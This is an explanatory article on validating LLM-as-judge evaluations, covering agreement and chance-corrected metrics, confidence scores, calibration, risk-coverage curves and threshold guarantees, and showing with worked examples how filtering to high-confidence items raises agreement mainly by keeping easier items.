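# Evaluating model outputs only on high-confidence items: effects on agreement and accuracy

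## What is filtered and what is measured

Developers often use one language model, called the judge model, to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Before relying on the judge model, evaluators normally have it and people label the same answers, then measure how often the labels match. Some evaluators count only the answers that the judge model, the people or both labeled with high confidence, which usually raises the match rate.

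In this example, which uses invented numbers, a judge model and a person each label the same 1,000 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable and mark each label as sure or unsure.

| | Answers | Same label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure | 500 | 460 | 92% |
| Only the model sure | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Only the person sure | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| Neither sure | 150 | 80 | 53% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |

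Agreement across all answers is 78%. An evaluator who counts only the answers where both were sure will report 92%, even though no labels have changed. On the other 500 answers, the two agree 64% of the time.

Some terms make this easier to talk about. An item is one thing to be judged: an answer in this case, elsewhere a text or a pair of research proposals. The reference label is the human label, or the combination of several human labels, against which the evaluator scores the model. A filter divides the items into a retained set and an excluded set, and coverage is the share that survives:

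coverage = retained items / all items

A joint filter keeps only the answers on which both the model and the person were sure. Here it keeps 500 of 1,000 answers, a coverage of 50%. A one-sided filter uses the confidence of only one party. Filtering on the model's confidence alone keeps 700 answers, of which 600 (86%) match. Filtering on the person's confidence alone keeps 650, of which 560 (also 86%) match.

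D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, gave GPT-5 and human annotators 100 sets of three short stories and asked which of two candidates was closer to a reference story in plot and themes. Two people judged each set, and the people and the model all rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The model agreed with the annotators 81% of the time overall, 92.8% of the time on the 69 sets where it gave its top confidence rating, and 97.0% of the time where the annotator also gave the top rating. These figures imply agreement of about 55% on the other 31 sets, close to the 50% expected from guessing. D K and Hatzel suggest using this cutoff to get more reliable labels from the model, and add that it probably selects easier items.

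Some research studies filters based only on model confidence. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept the model's verdict if its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise have it abstain. Raising the threshold increases agreement but reduces coverage, the share of items the model judges, so an agreement rate means little without the coverage. Evaluators plot this tradeoff as a risk-coverage curve. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the *Trust or Escalate* system agreed with the human majority more than 80% of the time while covering 79.1% of the items. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) recovers some of the lost coverage by sending uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining.

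Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) use a joint filter in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*. They asked people which argument was further to the left or right in each of 934 pairs from a British television debate programme. They then sorted the pairs into four groups by whether the people were confident and whether a set of twelve language models was. They counted the people as confident when at least three quarters of six votes went the same way, with ties as half votes. Strictly, this measures agreement among raters, since six hesitant people can still all pick the same side. Annotator confidence is how sure a rater says they are.

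An account of such filters has to explain why agreement rises when it does, which kind of agreement rises, and what an evaluator can conclude from the higher figure and about which items. Agreement does not always rise. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), one annotator agreed with the judge model no better on the 31 items they had felt surest about. The kind of agreement matters because a filter can improve the measured ordering of items while leaving the match on exact categories unchanged or making it worse.

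### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way, and accuracy is the share that a rater labels correctly. Suppose a model and a person each label 90% of items correctly, there are only two possible labels, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of the items (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). An evaluator who treats the person's labels as the truth will therefore put the model's accuracy at 82% instead of 90%. If the model and the person instead make the same mistakes on the same items, they will agree on every item, and the evaluator will put the model's accuracy at 100%, although it is still 90%.

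When two graders disagree, a third party can sometimes settle which was right. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, compared a judge model's verdicts with those of a simple program that checks whether an answer's text matches the correct one. The two agreed on 97.9% of 128,613 answers to closed questions. A non-expert annotator reviewed 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and found the judge right in 91.3% of those reviewed, mostly because the program mishandles synonyms and formatting. That puts the judge's error rate on these questions near 0.2%, rather than the 2.1% obtained by counting every disagreement as the judge's mistake.

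Much of what judge models grade, such as how readable a piece of code is or how kind a reply sounds, has no factual answer to check against. The only standard in these cases is a human label, so "accuracy" can only mean agreement with a rater, or a panel of raters, whom the evaluator has decided to trust.

The choice of human reference can matter more than the choice of model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, describes one in which the same judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time and the majority of experts 51% of the time. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one judge model score 1,600 news summaries that two panels had already rated. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with one another well,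 so they were not answering at random, but that consistency does not make their ratings valid. Their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, so they were apparently responding to something other than the quality of the summaries.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating a pooled label as the one correct answer. They re-examined studies in which judge models rated software text, using the median of several human ratings as the reference label. In one dataset, six people rated how well programmers' notes described their code changes, and all six gave the same score on only 8.5% of the notes. For the rest, the median is a reasonable summary of the human ratings, but a judge model that differs from it by one point may still agree with some of the raters.

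Reference labels can still be useful. The median rating of several careful experts may be the best standard available, and for many purposes the evaluator wants to know whether a model rates answers much as those experts do. Concluding that the model rates answers correctly also requires an argument that the experts' ratings are correct.

### The formulas

**Percent agreement** is the simplest measure:

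percent agreement = items with the same label / items compared

In the opening case, agreement is 780 / 1,000 = 78% over all answers and 460 / 500 = 92% over the retained set. When one of the two labels is the reference label, this fraction is called exact match or categorical accuracy. Within-one agreement is a looser version for ratings on a scale. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, defines it as the share of rating pairs that differ by at most one point.

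**Cohen's kappa** corrects for luck. Two raters who both say "acceptable" most of the time will often match even if neither reads the answers.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares of items in each category, summed over all categories. If the model and the person in the opening case each call 70% of the 1,000 answers acceptable, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.78 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

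Two cases show the effect of correcting for chance agreement. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an annotator and a judge model gave the same grade to 682 of 784 answers (87.0%). In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a researcher and a model sorting papers for a literature review agreed on 48 of 53 (90.6%). Kappa is 0.78 in both cases. The second pair had only two options and used one about twice as often as the other, so their expected chance agreement was 57%, compared with 41% for the first pair. A filter can also change how often each label occurs, and therefore chance agreement, so kappa may not rise when percent agreement does.

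Kappa has no natural pass mark, but one sensible benchmark is the agreement between human raters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured an average kappa of 0.801 between human raters and counted a judge model as human-like if its own average fell within one standard deviation of that.

**Quadratic-weighted kappa** is for ordered scales. Plain kappa counts a 4 where the person gave a 5 as just as bad as a 1. The weighted version squares the distance between the two ratings, so that near misses cost little and wide ones cost a lot:

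weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference / chance mean squared difference)

Suppose a person rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge rates them 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The mean expected by chance is 2.5, calculated by pairing each of the person's ratings with each of the judge's. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.80.

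Weighted kappa can make agreement look much better than exact match does on the same data, because it penalizes small misses less than large ones. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge model scored on a five-level scale how closely a proposed formula recovered a hidden law. On 135 formulas, the judge chose the same level as the human 66.7% of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.84, the same as between two humans. The judge was within one level of the human on 98.5% of the formulas, so nearly all its misses were small.

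**Spearman rank correlation** ignores the categories and asks only about order. The evaluator ranks the items by each rater's scores and compares the ranks. If there are no ties among n items:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

For the four answers above, the rank differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so rho is 1 − 12 / 60 = 0.80. A second judge is one point stricter than the person on every answer.

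| Person's ratings: 2, 3, 4, 5 | First judge: 2, 3, 5, 4 | Second judge: 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The second judge is better for picking the best answer from a batch, while the first is probably better for deciding which answers meet a fixed threshold of 4. The last two rows measure ordinal consistency, which is how well a judge preserves the order of items on a scale, although the second judge's strictness also lowers its weighted kappa.

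Rank correlation has a weakness on short scales. If 100 items are rated on a five-point scale, large groups of them must tie. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers dispute how well the usual coefficients handle so many ties.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is related to kappa and handles more than two raters and items with missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The evaluator chooses a measure of disagreement to suit the labels. For plain categories, all mismatches count equally, while on a scale, wider gaps count more. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators compared pairs of outputs from AI agents. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three said they were certain, and 0.270 on the other 109.

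Elangovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to using alpha and related measures on judge models. Statisticians designed these measures to test the reliability of human labelling. Alpha assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that nobody knows the right answer, and the correction for chance is meant to account for random slips. A model's errors tend to be systematic, so it repeats them when run again. Robinson and colleagues reported both alpha, which treats the model as one more rater, and the F1 score, a classification measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and here treats the human labels as the truth.

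The objection is strongest when both raters are models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that making scoring instructions clearer increased agreement among five judge models but not their agreement with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two frontier models from different vendors agreed at a kappa of 0.60 on 90 items, while the two human annotators agreed at 0.17 on the same items.

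## What model confidence tells an evaluator

To filter items by a judge model's confidence, an evaluator needs a confidence score for each one. The easiest way to get these scores is to prompt the model for a verdict and a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is. Any model can supply this stated confidence, but the numbers tend to bunch near the top of the scale.

Label probability is the probability a language model assigns to its verdict word. The model assigns a probability to each word it could write next, so when it is about to write "A" or "B" as its verdict, the evaluator can read the probability of each. This stops working if the model writes out its reasoning before its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested the method on a model that checks claims against evidence. Across 279 responses, the probability of the verdict word had a median of 1.000 and never fell below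 0.99998, because the written reasoning had already settled the verdict.

Another option is to run the same judge several times on the same item and count how often it gives the same verdict. If it answers "A" in eight of ten runs, its confidence is 80%. This takes more compute, and as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, the score is coarse. With five runs and two possible verdicts, it can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. An evaluator can also give the item to several different models and use the share that chose the most common verdict.

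Whatever its source, the score is useful for filtering only if the judge is wrong less often on confident items than on unconfident ones.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of how well confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect verdict are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the proportion of such bets that would be won, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 1 means that every correct verdict ranks above every incorrect one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that incorrect verdicts tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

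A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the items where it reports 80% confidence. To compute the expected calibration error, an evaluator groups the items by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose two judges label the same 100 items and each gets 80 right. Judge A reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. Judge B reports 80% on every item.

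| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 99% | 98% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Judge B | 80% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Judge A is badly calibrated because it is 98% sure of 20 verdicts that are all wrong, but keeping only the verdicts it is 99% sure of leaves 80 items with no errors. Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for filtering because it gives every verdict the same score, so any threshold keeps all of them or none. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point with a constant score like Judge B's.

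Rescaling can repair calibration without changing which sets of items a filter can retain. Turning Judge A's 99% into 100% and its 98% into 0% would make it perfectly calibrated but keep the items in the same order. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing rescaling preserves the order, and therefore the sets.

Confidence scores from real judges can also have similar calibration but differ in how well they rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. Jung and colleagues compared two scores for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers. Label probability and stated confidence had almost the same calibration error (0.217 and 0.215), but their AUROCs were 0.642 and 0.550. For a smaller judge, Mistral-7B, the AUROC of label probability was 0.457, so its more confident verdicts were slightly more likely to be wrong. *Measurement Validity and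 Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable difference in calibration error between stated, internal and repeated-run confidence. But repeated-run confidence had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that it separated high-accuracy items from low-accuracy items much better. This comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover different questions for each score.

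Calibration matters to an evaluator who takes the confidence number at face value. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence matches accuracy. Jung and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could get 90% agreement by keeping every GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 0.90. On a set of paired summaries, this met the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. An evaluator with some human labels can avoid the problem by measuring agreement at each confidence threshold.

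Ranking quality varies widely between models. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each, with a confidence from 0 to 100 for every answer. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across the models, confidence separated right from wrong answers best on applied and professional subjects (an average of 0.750) and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). A single model's AUROC can also vary widely by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. These models were answering questions with known answers, which is easier to score than judging, but the same lesson applies to judging. An evaluator should check how well confidence ranks the kind of item to be filtered.

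### The risk-coverage curve

Pattern recognition researchers call the option of declining to answer the "reject option", which Xu traces to Chow's 1957 work on reading printed characters. The risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between risk, the share of retained items that the judge gets wrong, and coverage, the share of all items retained.

To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the items from most to least confident, adds them one at a time, and plots the risk for the items included so far after each addition. Suppose a judge labels ten items and its verdicts differ from the reference labels on the fourth, eighth and tenth most confident.

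| Confidence threshold | Items retained | Coverage | Matches | Agreement | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 30% | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 4 | 40% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 7 | 70% | 6 | 86% | 14% |
| None | 10 | 100% | 7 | 70% | 30% |

The AUROC here is 0.76, because the correct verdict has the higher confidence in 16 of the 21 possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 still lowers agreement. When few items remain, one confident error changes agreement a lot, so the strict end of a curve is its least reliable part. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat apart from noise, and discarding items would not improve agreement.

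Tied scores limit how many items a filter can remove. In D K and Hatzel's study, GPT-5 gave most of the story sets its top rating, so even the strictest threshold keeps all of those sets.

### Twenty models and a correction

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, April 2026) presents risk-coverage curves for 20 models. Each model answered 524 questions, then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli combined the two decisions into a confidence score from 0 to 3.

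Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose with confidence, as an evaluator would hope, from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% on the most confident 30% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking had flat accuracy curves because they kept nearly all their answers. Gemini kept 96.6%, and its kept and withdrawn answers were equally accurate. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be more confident when it was wrong. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 11.3% on the most confident 10%, which would have meant that a confidence filter was selecting its mistakes.

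The DeepSeek-R1 result came from a scoring error, and Cacioli withdrew it in November 2026 in the second version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026). In one group of 72 free-text questions, DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71. The software recorded each refusal as a kept answer with a bet on it, the highest possible confidence, and then marked it wrong. The April figures imply that DeepSeek-R1 kept 95 answers, 24 of them correct, and the other 71 were the refusals.

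On the remaining 452 questions, DeepSeek-R1 kept 24 answers and all 24 were correct, but it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. It made only six errors, too few to show whether its withdrawals tracked correctness. It bet on five of those six errors but on only 39% of its correct answers. When Cacioli asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 in the exam study, DeepSeek-R1's ratings ranked its answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.769. Among the 20 models that took both tests, ranking quality on one test did not correlate with ranking quality on the other. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model's confidence will be useful under one prompt because it was useful under another.

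The same free-text questions affect all the April curves. The software graded them by matching text strings and marked 168 answers wrong. Cacioli regraded these and found that 83 were correct, while 73 were correct under a separate, stricter regrade. The exact figures for Sonnet 4.6 are therefore unreliable, although its confidence still tracks correctness in the corrected analysis. The flat curves also look less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and Qwen kept 26 of its 27, but Cacioli calculates that a model must make at least 35 errors, and keep them all, before chance can be ruled out at the study's standard. Accurate models make few errors, so an evaluator testing a confidence score has to plan for enough errors as well as enough items.

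Whether a model passes Cacioli's test also depends on the confidence threshold. When models stated their confidence from 0 to 100, most failed at a threshold of 50 because they rated nearly all their answers, including the wrong ones, above 50. Most passed at thresholds of 90 to 95.

### Guaranteeing a level of agreement

Choosing the threshold with the best-looking agreement on a small sample invites disappointment, since some thresholds will look good by luck. *Trust or Escalate*, the system of Jung and colleagues, replaces this with a statistical test. The evaluator chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with the human majority, alpha, and a tolerable chance, delta, that the method will miss that target. The aim is a threshold for which, with probability at least 1 − delta:

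P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − alpha

The test uses a calibration set, a sample of items that already have human labels. At each threshold, it counts the disagreements among the retained items and computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate that remains plausible given the count, and it lies further above the observed rate when there are fewer items. The search begins at the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step, stopping when the bound exceeds alpha. In this invented example, alpha and delta are both 10%:

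| Threshold | Retained | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | Fail |

The evaluator would use a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85, the observed disagreement rate is still under 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. Fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure keeps the evaluator from choosing a threshold that passed by chance. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses the same kind of bound for factual verdicts, where it limits actual errors instead of disagreements with people. It searches many pairs of thresholds for the best one, so the chosen pair could pass by chance. For this reason, it also reports a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs.

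The guarantee is useful only if it leaves enough items, which depends on how well confidence ranks them. Jung and colleagues therefore designed a new score called simulated annotators. They prompt the judge five times for each item, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the judge's label probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average falls and so does the confidence. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, this raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 and cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

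When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' preferences in the examples with random ones, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the gain in ranking did not come from imitating real people. Much of it apparently came from varying the prompt and averaging the results, which an evaluator can do without any annotator data.

The full system starts with a cheap judge, passes items to stronger judges when confidence is too low, and abstains only if the strongest is also unsure. On the paired summaries, it reached each target on average, but coverage fell as the targets rose.

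| Target agreement | Agreement reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

The search starts at the strictest confidence threshold because Jung and colleagues assume that disagreement generally falls as confidence rises. If the most confident verdicts are among the worst, the search can fail at its first step and retain nothing, even though a looser threshold would have met the target.

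Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, added 500 AlpacaEval items to the original data and found that GPT-4's agreement with people did not rise steadily with its confidence, whether confidence was measured by label probability or simulated annotators. To address this, they train a small neural network to rank items by confidence. They run the judge on each item with many different subsets of the example preferences and feed the resulting probabilities to the network. The network trains on pairs of items, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it did not, and learns to score the first above the second by a margin.

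This improves the ranking in all the reported comparisons. For Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval, the AUROC rises from 0.616 with simulated annotators to 0.705. It also takes more data and computation, because the network needs about 3,000 training examples for each dataset and the method as described runs the judge 155 times per item.

Jin and colleagues then used both scores in Jung and colleagues' system. They set a target of 85% agreement and a delta of 10%, so the system should reach the target in about 90% of runs.

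| Dataset | Runs that reached the target, simulated annotators | Runs that reached the target, learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless replies) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The fix only partly works. On HH-RLHF, the system still missed its target about half the time, and with another set of judges it fell short of 90% on all four datasets. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses the same failure by splitting the judgment into two stages. The judge first narrows the candidate answers to a shortlist and then picks from it, with a separate measure of confidence and agreement at each stage.

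An evaluator using any of these methods should compare confidence with agreement on labeled items before relying on the guarantee. The calibration items must also resemble the items the judge will later evaluate, because the bound does not apply to a different population.

### Confident errors

A confidence score can rank items correctly on average and still miss one kind of error. Xu's study examines claims with conflicting evidence, such as the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a caveat about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. The judges could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence, and their prompt included detailed criteria for choosing "conflicting". A panel of three models still labeled the mask claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

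The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. Its confidence was above 0.85 on 24 of those 28. Confidence averaged 0.902 on the 28 unwarranted verdicts and 0.933 on the one-sided verdicts that were correct. A filter relies on this kind of difference, but the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

A confidence threshold of 0.90 removed 12 of the 28 unwarranted verdicts and 13 of the 78 correct ones. Raising it to 0.95 would have left only two unwarranted verdicts but removed more correct ones. The panel's calibration error on claims with one-sided evidence was only 0.07, so it did not reveal the unwarranted verdicts. The labels come from the dataset, and Xu did not finish an independent check of them, so some of the 28 verdicts may be defensible.

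A more specific question distinguished these errors from correct verdicts better. Xu showed four newer judges the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether it contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims (66%) on which it had given a one-sided verdict, but for only 7.5% of the claims where a one-sided verdict was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 had similar results. The other two judges often answered no even for claims they had labeled conflicting, so Xu discarded their answers. The evaluator must also know what kind of error to ask about.

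Adding judges does not necessarily help, because models trained on similar data can share a bias. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes panels that reach near-unanimous verdicts for the same wrong reason, so a high vote share can be misleading. The paper's risk score combines disagreement within the panel with other warning signs, such as a verdict that changes when the two answers swap places. On a set of chatbot comparisons with 17 judges, the majority verdict was wrong 34.3% of the time overall and 19.5% of the time on the half of the items with the lowest risk scores. The same filter worked much better on exam questions, where it reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 6.2%.

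### Model confidence and human disagreement

An evaluator might hope that a judge is least confident on the items people disagree on. Filtering by model confidence would then also remove the items with doubtful reference labels, and the evaluator would not need to ask the annotators how sure they were.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with disagreement among human labelers. They used two sets of images that many people had labeled, one of everyday objects and animals and one of facial expressions. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 for the objects and from 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces. On 50.4% of the object images and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models gave the same label while the people were divided.

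The 50.4% figure overstates how much people disagreed about the object images, because each image had around 50 labelers and a single dissenter was enough to count them as divided. Most of those images drew little disagreement, and the models' majority label was correct on all but eight of the 5,044. The face results are a greater concern because far more people disagreed about the faces, and the models' majority label was wrong on 103 of the 1,195 face images where only the people were divided.

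Singh and Pakrashi also filtered the images, keeping only those on which the models' average confidence was above 0.95. This kept 84% of the object images and 49% of the faces. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human disagreement fell from 0.075 to 0.057 for the objects and from 0.247 to 0.156 for the faces. The filter therefore removed some of the human disagreement but left most of it. Most of these classifiers were trained with one label per image and no information about how many people had disagreed, so little in their training would make their confidence reflect human doubt.

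Language models show a similar pattern on content moderation. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate posts for qualities such as hatefulness and violence, using datasets that preserve each annotator's rating. The models were generally less certain about posts on which the annotators disagreed more. In cases where a model chose a rating that no annotator had chosen, the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more confident than the two smaller ones, with 1 and 1.5 billion. This result may not extend to the much larger models that evaluators normally use as judges. A dataset with about 32 annotators per post had the fewest model ratings that no annotator had chosen, partly because that many people will together use most of the scale.

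Jung and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that their system abstains largely on items people find subjective. Their score averages over several simulated annotators, so it may reflect human disagreement better than a single classifier's confidence does. Even so, the correlations in the image study are low enough that filtering by annotators' confidence will often drop different items than filtering by the model's. An evaluator should therefore measure human uncertainty directly.

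## Why requiring both sides to be confident raises agreement

A judge model and a person tend to find the same items easy, and on those items both are more confident and more often right. Keeping only the items on which both are confident therefore leaves an easier set, so agreement rises even though no label changes.

### Two kinds of item

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Of 1,000 items, 600 are easy and 400 are hard. There are two possible labels, and each is correct for half of the easy items and half of the hard ones. The judge and the person each correctly label 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and their mistakes are independent within each group. Each is confident on 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. Within each group, a rater's confidence is unrelated to the other rater's confidence and to whether either rater is correct.

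With two labels, the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement on easy items = 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

agreement on hard items = 0.60² + 0.40² = 52.0%

Across all items, agreement is 0.6 × 90.5% + 0.4 × 52.0% = 75.1%. Filtering raises it:

| | All items | Model confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 600 | 540 | 486 |
| Hard items | 400 | 120 | 36 |
| Coverage | 100% | 66% | 52.2% |
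| Easy items as a share of those retained | 60% | 81.8% | 93.1% |
| Agreement | 75.1% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Agreement rises only because the mix of easy and hard items changes, not because either rater improved on any item. In every column, the two raters agree on 90.5% of the easy items and 52.0% of the hard ones. They agree on 61.2% of the 478 items that the joint filter drops.

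The joint filter produces higher agreement than the one-sided filter because the person's confidence gives more evidence about which items are easy. The full set has 1.5 easy items for every hard one. A rater is three times as likely to be confident on an easy item as on a hard one (90% against 30%), so filtering on one rater triples the ratio to 4.5, and filtering on both triples it again to 13.5. The second filter helps only if the two raters' confidence is at least partly independent. If the person were confident on exactly the same items as the model, the joint filter would keep the same 660 items as the one-sided filter.

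Kappa rises for the same reason as percent agreement, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for item difficulty. The two labels stay equally common after filtering, so chance agreement stays at 50%. Kappa is 0.81 on the easy items and 0.04 on the hard ones, and each kappa in the table is an average of these two values, weighted by the shares of easy and hard items.

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) applies a simpler version of this model to human annotators, in which they always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If easy and hard items have the same mix of labels, kappa estimates the share of easy items. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often. Kappa is 0.8, so about 800 items are easy, and the other 100 or so agreements are hard items on which the annotators matched by chance.

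Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite their own work on metaphor as partial support for the coin-flip assumption. In that work, annotators withdrew some of their markings when they looked at the texts again four to eight weeks later. They also call the model a simplification, since items may have many degrees of difficulty.

### Whether people and models find the same items hard

Filtering on the judge's confidence raises agreement much more if the items that are hard for the judge also tend to be hard for the person. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether language models and people find the same texts hard. They had 13 language models and three PhD students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. The models disagreed with one another more on the texts that the students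 disagreed about.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and the instructions. When they clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. The three students, who were also the paper's authors, had mostly reconstructed the instructions from published articles, which could have added ambiguity. The main findings held for three studies with the original, more detailed instructions.

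A model's confidence can also identify items that are easier for people. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists graded 115 throat biopsy slides without seeing an AI model's output for the same slides. The pathologists' kappa, weighted by the distance between grades, was 0.731 on the slides where the model was confident and 0.522 on the others.

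Selecting items on which humans are confident can also raise their agreement with a model. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, asked five clinicians to rate the suicide risk in 125 synthetic journal entries as none, low, moderate or high, and to give their confidence from 1 to 10. A panel of five GPT models rated the same entries. The last column below measures agreement between the panel and the clinicians' consensus only on whether the risk was at least moderate, the level at which a clinician would intervene.

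| Clinicians' average confidence | Entries | Kappa among clinicians | Panel matches clinicians on intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5 | 42 | 0.12 | 83% |
| 7.5 to just under 8.5 | 62 | 0.63 | 95% |
| 8.5 or higher | 21 | 1.00 | 100% |

The clinicians' confidence predicted how well they agreed with one another and how well the models agreed with them. The perfect scores in the last row come from 21 entries. A panel that matched the clinicians 87% of the time in the long run would still match them on all 21 about one time in twenty.

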